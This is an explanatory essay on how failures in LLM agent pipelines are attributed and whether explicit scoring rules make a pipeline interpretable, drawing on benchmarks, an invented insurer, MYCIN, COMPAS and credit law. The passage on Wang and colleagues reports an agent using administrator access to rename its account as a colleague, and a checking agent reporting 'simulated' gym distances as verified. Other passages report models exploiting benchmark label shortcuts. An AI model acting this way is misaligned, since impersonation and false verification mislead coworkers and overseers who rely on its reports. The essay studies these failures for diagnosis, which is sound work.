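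This definition resembles the but-for test, but the experts did not rerun the failures. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, point out that annotators cannot obtain a perfect replacement for a step or regenerate the run from that point. The labels are therefore the experts' judgments about what would have happened. Before discussing the cases, each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

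The definition also identifies at most one responsible component. In claim C, both the document model and the judge were wrong. If the document model ran first, the label would name only that model, because correcting its score, as the definition uses the term, also makes the judge's later answer correct. An engineer who relied on the label would repair only the document model, and the claim would still not be paid. Claim B contains no wrong verdict, so the definition identifies no component there.

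Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having an LLM find the agent and the step. At best, these methods found 53.5% of the agents and 14.2% of the steps, and on the longer runs none found more than 8.77% of the decisive steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for recent commercial models. Its short test runs average 9 steps and its long ones 29.

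| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Even the best model picks the wrong step in almost half of the short runs and about 60% of the long ones. The percentages fit a test set of 63 short and 28 long runs, so its 39.3% success rate on the long runs is probably 11 out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be between 24% and 58%. The comparison with those first results is approximate because the tests used different parts of the collection. None of the small open models in the same comparison found the right step in more than 10.7% of the long runs, so Zheng and colleagues are too pessimistic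 about steps when they call the commercial models' advantage on these runs modest.

A wrong answer may also be far from the right one. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that, in tests with a small model, many predictions on long runs were more than 30 steps away from the labeled step. An engineer who started reading at the predicted step would then gain nothing from the prediction.

### Cheaper and more specialised methods

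Several researchers have tried to avoid calling a large model for every failure. In *StepFinder*, Zhu (2026) reports better step-level results on Who&When than LLM-based methods, with 79% less computing time than the fastest of them. OAT, a method by Yeh and colleagues, needs no labeled failures. It uses about 100 successful runs to learn what normal progress looks like in a language model's internal representations, then marks steps that deviate from it.

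OAT reached an F1 score of 0.44 on runs like those it had learned from, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. However, an older method for detecting unusual data, which looked at each step separately, reached 0.41. On Who&When, OAT's better version reached only 0.23. When it marked three steps per run, the labelled step was among them in 45% of runs. Such a method can suggest where to start reading, but the unusual steps it detects need not have caused the failure, and a judge that misreads the same clause in every claim might look normal.

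*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that models how errors spread between agents. The method found the responsible step more often than the methods it was compared with on both parts of Who&When, but was less accurate at naming the responsible agent on some of the longer runs. This may be because a method built around certain patterns of failure misses others.

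An insurer with a single pipeline has an easier task than the ones in these benchmarks, because its failures are likely to repeat. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined failures in three existing systems and found that, in one system, two types accounted for about 95% of failures. They match new runs against a store of known failures, partly because an LLM judge may analyse the same failure correctly one time and wrongly the next. In preliminary tests, the F1 scores for diagnosis were between 63% and 79%.

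Zheng and colleagues tried to get more out of small models by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the faulty step from a model's internal activations. For Qwen 7B, the probe found 47.6% of the faulty steps in short runs, while the best of three prompts found 14.3%. They conclude that the models contain knowledge about the failure that does not appear in their answers. But the probe learned from labelled failures, so it may instead have picked up regularities in the labels that have little to do with finding an error.

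### Labels that can be guessed

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three newer benchmarks for such regularities. In Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, the developers create failures by adding an instruction at one step that makes the agent go wrong. In a typical error, an agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step noted that the book was not there. A model has to compare the two steps to detect this properly.

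Xu and Gao wrote a classifier that was given only one step at a time, so it could not make this comparison. It relied on the frequencies of words, including common ones such as "already" and "so". In the 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent for text games, it picked the labelled step every time. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, found 58.8% of the faulty steps in these runs. The classifier was also right in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of another system.

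An even simpler way to guess was to choose the last step with any written reasoning, without reading it. This gave the right answer in 310 of 311 runs because ALFAgent's resumed steps, which followed the inserted error, contained no reasoning.

To test whether models exploited this, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 percentage points. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% before the change and lost 31 to 99 points. They had learned to rely on where the reasoning ended, so an insurer that chose one for its high score would have had a poor debugging tool.

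The other two benchmarks had different weaknesses. In AFTraj, a word classifier that saw only the current step and GPT-4.1 were each right on 82 of 163 failures. The classifier was better on inserted errors, 65.7% against 48.1%, but much worse on errors that agents made themselves, 20.0% against 54.5%. They tied only because about two thirds of the failures came from inserted errors. In Aegis, blaming every agent gave an F1 score of 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer had to name exactly the right agents, blaming everyone was correct in 1.5% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 20.7%.

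Xu and Gao acknowledge that the text of a faulty step in ALFAgent may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to spot it there. The classifier's success proves that a model can get a perfect score without comparing steps, but not that it used a meaningless trace of the insertion. They did not audit the original Who&When, whose failures arose naturally, so their results do not show that the scores in the table above have the same problem.

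### One label, five origins

A correct label may give an engineer too little information. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer for the remaining 81 turns. A label such as "the agent got stuck" would be correct, but it would point the engineer to the waiting instead of the renaming or the misdirected message.

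Wang and colleagues therefore designed a record that follows an error from its origin to the visible failure. It also states whether the run contained contradicting evidence and what anyone did about it. They applied this to 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 44 runs, the usual label would include "incorrect verification", meaning that a check approved something wrong. The origins of the errors differed:

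| Origin | Runs | What a check should have compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 16 | The decision with the available information |
| Invented fact or result | 16 | The claim with its source |
| Task garbled when one agent passed it to another | 6 | The task as received with the user's request |
| Misread or dropped observation | 4 | The belief with the original observation |
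| Defective instructions | 2 | The instructions with what the user needed |

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and they acknowledged it but continued in 19. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

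These numbers don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the study includes only failures. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects itself is more likely to succeed, and successful runs are not in the data. Still, many of the failures could have been detected from information already in the run. Some component or agent flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the underlying error. Typically, an agent made a new plan that still relied on the mistaken belief.

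In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues place the origin earlier than the labeled step, often because the plan already contained a wrong assumption. The two coincide in 40 runs, and the origin is later in 11. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since the earliest error that leads to a failure may not be the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The annotator was a language model, Claude, and nobody has yet compared its annotations with human ones. A human check might well change some of the origins in the table.

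A text search of all 184 original transcripts, independent of those annotations, showed that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped 26 of the 58 long runs. In 25 of them, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark lists an agent other than the coordinating one as responsible in 21 of these 25 runs. A model that correctly identified the crash as the source of the answer would therefore lose points, which makes the scores for long runs in the earlier table hard to interpret.

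### What structured records add

A reader can answer some narrow questions from a transcript without deciding who was to blame. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) let an auditor ask about one aspect of an action. When an agent cancels a flight booking, the auditor might ask which policy permitted the cancellation, or where the booking number came from. The two questions lead to different steps in the same transcript. In a test with 1,041 such questions, their system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model.

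That is still wrong about one time in three, and a structured record could contain this information from the start. If the agent had stored the source of the booking number with the action, nobody would have to infer it. Liu and colleagues also say that their method finds the basis of an action in the visible text, not what caused the model to act. The same limit applies to the clauses the Bitcoin judge quoted.

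Structured records also let an investigator test an accusation. If a language model reads the transcript of claim A and attributes the refusal to the judge, the investigator can replay the claim with c = 1 and confirm that the agent would have paid. If the language model attributes it to the document model, she can replace the score with an expert's value and see that the refusal remains. For agents that choose their own steps, Xu and Gao mention DoVer, a method that edits the suspected step and reruns the agent. Yeh and colleagues object that such reruns cost more and require an environment that can be restored at every step. An insurer usually cannot restore an outside service to its state on 4 March.

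A language model is more useful for finding errors that recomputation can't find. Changing c shows that the judge's verdict caused the refusal of claim A, but not that the judge misread clause 14. A model that reads the clause and the judge's explanation might find the misreading, and an expert could then check it. The model could also detect a missing page or a garbled instruction that isn't described in any field of the record.

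Neither method has been tested in these studies on the same decisions as the other. Chaughule and colleagues did not ask a language model to name the responsible component from their transcripts, and the Who&When tests did not involve recomputing outcomes from stored verdicts. The 94% of credit given to flags cannot be meaningfully compared with the 39.3% of steps found, because the first is a share of responsibility within a pipeline and the second is an accuracy. The studies also do not show how much a transcript reader would improve if it received verdicts, thresholds and dependencies in separate fields instead of plain text.

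A fair test would take cases that a pipeline had decided correctly and change known verdicts, inputs or thresholds in them. One group of investigators would get the transcripts and a language model, another the structured records and a program for recomputing outcomes, and a third both. The test would have to measure the components they named, the time they needed and the errors they repaired. It should also include cases like claim B, in which every verdict is correct, because a method that must always name a faulty component will get them wrong.

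## Whether rule-based grading makes a pipeline interpretable

The last step of the claims pipeline is a short formula that anyone can read. It is tempting to conclude from this that the whole pipeline is interpretable:

1. The combining rule is explicit.
2. Anyone who can read an explicit rule can explain why a case ended in its outcome tier.
3. A system is interpretable if people can explain why its cases end as they do.
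4. Therefore the pipeline is interpretable.

The agent refused Claim A after the judge misread the policy. With the rule and the decision record, a clerk can tell the customer that her documents scored 0.90, the amount scored 0.70 and the judge answered no, for a total of 0.59, just below the review threshold. This correctly and fully explains how the three verdicts led to a refusal. But the customer will probably ask why the judge answered no, and the formula doesn't show that.

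Written out in full, the outcome for a claim x is

d = g(f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x))

where each f is one of the components. Only g is explicit. The judge, f₂, is a large language model whose parameters nobody can read as reasons. The word "explain" therefore changes its meaning in the course of the argument. In the second statement it means getting from the verdicts to the tier, and in the third it means getting from the claim to the tier. The two come to the same thing only if the verdicts themselves need no explanation. That is sometimes the case, for example when a rule refuses claims that arrive after a deadline and its only input is the date of arrival.

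### What a readable sum lets people understand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretable" for several properties, often without defining it. He distinguished three levels at which a model can be transparent. The preprint *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his levels and calls interpretability ill-defined.

| Level | What a person can do | The sum, given a, c and p | The whole pipeline |
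|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time | Yes | No |
| Decomposability | Give an intuitive explanation of each input, parameter and calculation | Only in part | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Understand how the training algorithm behaves, for example whether it always reaches the same solution | Not applicable, because people chose the weights | No |

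A clerk who starts from the stored verdicts can calculate 0.59 by hand, so the sum clearly passes the first test. To simulate the pipeline, however, the clerk would have to start from the claim form, the receipts and the policy, and do three models' calculations by hand.

Decomposability requires each input to be understandable on its own, which, as Lipton points out, rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. The verdicts in the claims pipeline at least have names, but Tull and colleagues distinguish between giving a variable a meaning and giving its values a meaning. One might know that a variable in an image model stands for brightness without knowing whether 0 is dark or light. The judge's verdict c has both kinds of meaning, since c = 0 means "not covered". The authenticity score a has only the first kind, because a score of 0.90 has no clear meaning until somebody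 checks how often documents with that score are genuine.

The weights are harder to understand than they look. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. The insurer's weights could be misleading in a similar way. If the document model gives lower scores to receipts for unusually large sums, the size of a claim affects the total twice. The weight of 0.2 for the amount then understates its influence, and the formula doesn't show this.

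*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines the third level differently from Lipton. It counts a model as algorithmically transparent if people can understand the procedure that produces its output, as with a program that finds the most similar earlier case and copies its result. The sum would pass this test, but the judge would not.

*Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a small experiment to show that a model can be easy to simulate but hard to understand. The author trained a decision tree to recognise handwritten digits from the brightness of 784 pixels. The tree is right half the time, and anyone could follow its steps because it checks at most three pixels per image. But it is unclear why it checks those pixels. A tree of the same size that used features people can recognise, such as the number of corners, made more sense but performed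 much worse.

### How many rules a person can follow

Lipton argues that rule-based systems, linear models and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that the size of a model can be very different from the work needed for one case. For example, a full decision tree with ten levels contains 1,023 tests, but each case passes through only ten of them. Those ten are enough to show a customer why an insurer refused her claim, but an auditor who wants to know which kinds of customer the tree refuses needs all 1,023.

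Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, measure simplicity by counting the conditions in all the rules. They combine this measure with scores for accuracy and stability. Stability is the overlap between the rules an algorithm learns from two separate samples. If it learns five rules from each sample and two rules appear in both sets, the stability is 2 × 2 / (5 + 5) = 0.4.

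Suppose the insurer used the single rule "pay if the documents are authentic, the policy covers the claim and the amount is plausible". Its simplicity index is 3 because it has three conditions. A rule with three conditions about the customer's age, postcode and date of claim would also score 3, because the index does not depend on how hard it is to establish whether a condition holds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) calls simplicity a widely used and practical proxy for transparency. This proxy works for a model that reads its inputs directly, but in a pipeline, a developer can make the rule as simple as she likes by moving the difficult part into a component.

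### When rules do make a system interpretable

Rudin (2018) is the strongest advocate of simple models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that organisations should not use a black box, a model too complicated or secret for people to understand, with a second model to explain it. The explanation can't be entirely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which.

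Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS learned a replacement from data on Broward County, Florida, that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
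- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, the two models had similar false positive and false negative rates.

A defendant can check this model with a birth certificate and a criminal record. Mistakes are also less likely with fewer entries. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, independently, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they would notice such an omission at once if they were reading the three rules.

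Rudin also finds that, contrary to common belief, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more. Vidal and Ferry similarly note that many different models often reach nearly the same accuracy, so an organisation can choose an understandable one with little loss of accuracy.

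Rudin's case is convincing when the rules are few, their inputs mean something to the people who use them, and someone can check each input without relying on the model. The insurer's formula has few rules. Its coverage input is meaningful, and a person can check it by reading the policy. The two scores are only partly meaningful, and a person can hardly check a plausibility score of 0.70 without the model. By Rudin's standard, then, the claims pipeline uses a readable sum to combine the outputs of three black boxes.

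For some claims, such as food that spoiled in a power cut, the insurer could replace the plausibility model with a limit on the amount and a check of the electricity company's outage records. Both inputs would be facts that the customer can dispute. Deciding whether an exclusion clause applies to an unusual accident requires interpreting language, and a short list of rules is unlikely to replace the judge there. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take much more expertise and computing effort to build. She wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but her examples are mostly predictions from structured data, not the interpretation of contracts.

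### Rules without their reasons

A person may be able to follow a rule without understanding it, even if every input is a plain fact. William Clancey found this with MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that helped doctors identify infections and choose drugs. MYCIN consisted of several hundred if-then rules and could display the reasoning behind its questions. When it prompted a doctor to enter whether a patient was a "compromised host" and the doctor typed WHY, it printed the rule and a message that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Typing WHY again led one step further back, to whether the patient was taking steroids, and then to which bacteria might be causing the meningitis.

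Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, describes what happened when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule existed, because nobody had entered the reason. A student who knows only the rule cannot judge when to break it, such as when a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug works.

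Clancey found three kinds of knowledge that the authors of the rules had used but not written down:

| Missing knowledge | In MYCIN | At the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Support: why a rule is right | Tetracycline damages growing teeth | Why the amount has a weight of 0.2 |
| Strategy: why steps come in a certain order | Establish that the infection is meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial | Why a program checks the documents before it calls the judge |
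| Structure: how the concepts are grouped | Common and unusual causes of meningitis | Which claims count as unusually large |

The order of a rule's conditions could also encode a fact that the rule didn't state. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), which looks back at the article, gives the example of age and alcoholism. If a rule tests the patient's age first, the program never asks about alcoholism when the patient is a small child. Only the order of the conditions records the doctors' knowledge that small children are not alcoholics, so an engineer who rearranged the conditions would delete that knowledge without noticing. Other features of the order had no meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a given question in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it often asked something first only because somebody had typed that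 rule earlier.

Clancey reports that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and hesitantly. It is therefore unfair to demand a complete justification from a program when nobody demands one from a doctor, but the doctors' difficulty does not make the program's rules more interpretable.

The objection is easier to answer for a combining rule than for MYCIN, because there is so little to justify. The insurer can store a note with version 12 of its rule, stating who set the weight for the amount at 0.2, on what evidence, and what had gone wrong under version 11. By 1993 Clancey no longer believed that a rule had one objective justification, and he recommended recording what had gone wrong when the previous version was used. He had also concluded that a "glass box" is a relation between a program's design and the people who work with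 it, rather than a property of the program alone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines explainability only with respect to a given audience. The insurer's formula may be clear to its actuaries but meaningless to its customers.

But no such note can justify the judge's individual answers, because nobody wrote rules for how it reads a policy. Having the judge generate justifications doesn't solve this either, since in the Bitcoin pipeline it generated them even for cases that a rule had decided.

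### Do people notice more errors when they can see the model?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the expectation that transparency helps people catch mistakes. They ran four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear model, a weighted sum like the insurer's. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same flats with the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

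Seeing the weights helped participants predict what the model would do, provided it used only two features. Seeing them didn't make participants follow the model more closely when that would have improved their estimates. On ordinary flats, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

To test whether people noticed errors, the researchers included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

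| Experiment | Participants | Special feature | Effect of seeing the weights on this flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to the US average | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 999 | People made their own estimate before they saw the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the flat was unusual | People corrected the model less without the warning; no clear effect with it |

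Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the flat. The fourth experiment supports this, because one line of text pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. The third experiment differed from the first two in several ways, so it is weaker evidence that making an estimate first helps.

These were laypeople looking at one model of house prices, and a trained claims handler might behave differently. Transparency also helped the researchers, who saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Finding that flaw in a black box would have been much harder. A readable rule may therefore be more useful to an investigator who has time to search for weaknesses than to someone who has to approve fifty cases in a morning. The insurer could show its handlers the claim first, ask for their own view, and add a warning if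 the claim is unusual in some way, with the formula one click away.

Later experiments tested explanations of more complex models. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, had 457 clinicians diagnose patients from written cases. Without help they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Adding images that highlighted what the model had relied on still left accuracy 9.1 points lower than without help, and the small improvement could be due to chance. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solving mazes with an AI's help relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made an answer much easier to check than to work out. This favours showing a claims handler the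 clause that the judge relied on, which takes a minute to read, over showing her the weights.

### One set of rules, different laboratories

Medical genetics offers a test of explicit combining rules, with people supplying the verdicts. A laboratory that finds an unusual variant in a patient's DNA has to decide whether the variant causes disease. Since 2015, many laboratories have followed *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, which Richards and colleagues wrote for two American professional bodies, the ACMG and the AMP.

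The guidelines list 28 kinds of evidence, each with a code. Sixteen count towards disease and twelve against it. The letters of a code give the direction and strength of the evidence:

- PS3 is strong evidence for disease: a well-established laboratory test shows that the variant damages the gene's function.
- PM2 is moderate evidence: the variant is absent from databases of the general population, or extremely rare in them.
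- PP3 is supporting evidence: computer programs predict that the variant is harmful.

A fixed set of rules then converts the codes into one of five tiers: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. For instance, one strong and one moderate code make a variant likely pathogenic. Tavtigian and colleagues (2020) turned these rules into a sum of points. Supporting evidence for disease counts 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, and evidence against disease counts negatively. A variant with 6 to 9 points is likely pathogenic, and one with 0 to 5 is of uncertain significance.

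Suppose three laboratories assess the same variant. They agree on PM2 and PP3 and disagree only about whether the functional test is good enough.

| Laboratory | View of the functional test | Points | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong evidence | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | Likely pathogenic |
| 2 | Moderate evidence | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | Uncertain |
| 3 | Not reliable enough to count | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | Uncertain |

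All three applied the sum correctly. The difference matters to the patient because doctors may act on a likely pathogenic variant but generally should not base treatment on an uncertain one.

Amendola and colleagues (2016) measured how often laboratories agree in practice. Nine laboratories classified 99 variants, with nine variants classified by all of them and the other 90 by three laboratories each. Using the new guidelines, they agreed on the tier for only 34% of the variants. Agreement was also 34% when they used their own usual methods, so sharing an explicit rule had not made the results more consistent.

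After the laboratories compared their codes and discussed the differences, agreement rose to 71%. This is the best evidence for explicit rules in this area. By comparing codes, two laboratories could see that they disagreed about one functional test and argue about that, instead of exchanging general opinions about the variant. But some disagreements remained, and agreement does not prove that the shared answer is correct.

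In a later study, Harrison and colleagues (2017) compared classifications that four laboratories had submitted to the public database ClinVar. The laboratories agreed on 88.3% of 6,169 variants. They reassessed 242 of the others using the ACMG/AMP guidelines and shared their internal data, which resolved 211. They still disagreed on the other 31 because they applied the guidelines differently. The 88.3% is not comparable with the earlier study's starting figure, because that study's 99 variants were chosen to cover all five tiers, while the later study used whatever the laboratories had submitted.

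The insurer's judge has the same problem as these laboratories. If another model, or the same model on another day, interprets clause 14 differently, the formula produces a different tier even though the arithmetic is correct. Unlike the judge, the geneticists could at least ask each other why they had assigned a code and change their minds.

### What the law accepts as a reason

Laws on automated decisions offer a more practical standard, because they state what a company must tell the person concerned. These duties differ from the duty to keep logs, since a company can have a complete log and still give a poor reason for its decision.

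In the United States, Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9) requires that when a lender gives its reasons for refusing credit, they be specific and include the principal ones. The regulation expressly rejects the statement that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". A refusal letter that gave only the total and the threshold would therefore not be enough, even if accurate.

The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Other methods that produce similar results are also acceptable.

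Suppose an invented lender requires 60 points, and an applicant has 50:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 16 | +2 | 22 | −4 |
| Time in current job | 6 | 12 | −6 | 15 | −9 |
| Payment history | 12 | 21 | −9 | 19 | −7 |
| Existing debt | 14 | 12 | +2 | 13 | +1 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | −11 | 69 | −19 |

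The first method ranks her payment history as the main reason, followed by her time in her job. The second reverses that order and puts income third, although her income was higher than that of people who barely passed. The same rule and record thus support two different letters, and the lender may send either.

A principal reason also need not be a but-for cause. If the applicant's payment history had earned the 21 points that applicants who just passed received, her total would have been 59, one point too low, and the lender would still have refused her. She might therefore spend years improving her payment history and still be refused.

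The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "payment history" is enough. If a language model had read her bank statements and assigned the 12 points, the letter would be just as short, and she could not tell from it whether the model had misread a transfer as a missed payment. However, if a lender combines a scoring system with a separate judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed, and if a single factor led to automatic refusal, the lender must name it. A decision record provides this information. Regulation B applies to credit, so it would not cover the insurer's claims.

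The EU's GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice has interpreted these provisions in two cases about credit scores.

In SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a loan after a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. The legally important decision can therefore lie in a component rather than in the final rule. The insurer's judge has a similar influence, because the agent never pays a claim with c = 0. However, the Court was dealing with two separate companies, not two parts of one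 pipeline.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

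The insurer's formula is simple, but sending it to a customer would not explain how her data became a, c and p. The explanation suggested by the Court is also hard to provide. The insurer can replay claim A and show that it would have ended in payment if c had been 1, but c isn't part of the customer's data. To find out whether a differently worded claim form would have changed the outcome, the insurer has to call the judge again, and the answer may vary between calls. With Rudin's three rules, by contrast, a defendant could work out the effect of one fewer offence without help.

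The Court's suggestion fits research on explanations in general. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask "why" usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and want a few relevant causes in a form they can question. Lipton adds that people can contest a decision only if its explanation contains statements that could turn out to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they do. For example, if the customer is told "The judge found that clause 14 excludes your claim," she can read the clause, reply that it applies only to commercial freezers, and ask the insurer to recalculate the total. If she is told "Your authenticity score was 0.40," she can dispute only the number.

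### The claim that survives

Solozobov's decision records allow a complete causal reconstruction of the claims pipeline only from the verdicts onwards. All three components are machine-learning models, and he accepts that his records do not show how such a model reaches its output. His claim that the records allow a full causal reconstruction of hybrid systems such as this one is therefore too strong.

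A fixed combining rule does guarantee that the last step can be traced. With a good record, anyone can trace the refusal of claim A to the judge's verdict and then compare that verdict with clause 14. This is a considerable advantage over a single model that reads the claim and returns "refused". But this traceability falls short of interpretability, because nobody can tell from the rule why the judge misread the clause or which other claims it will misread.
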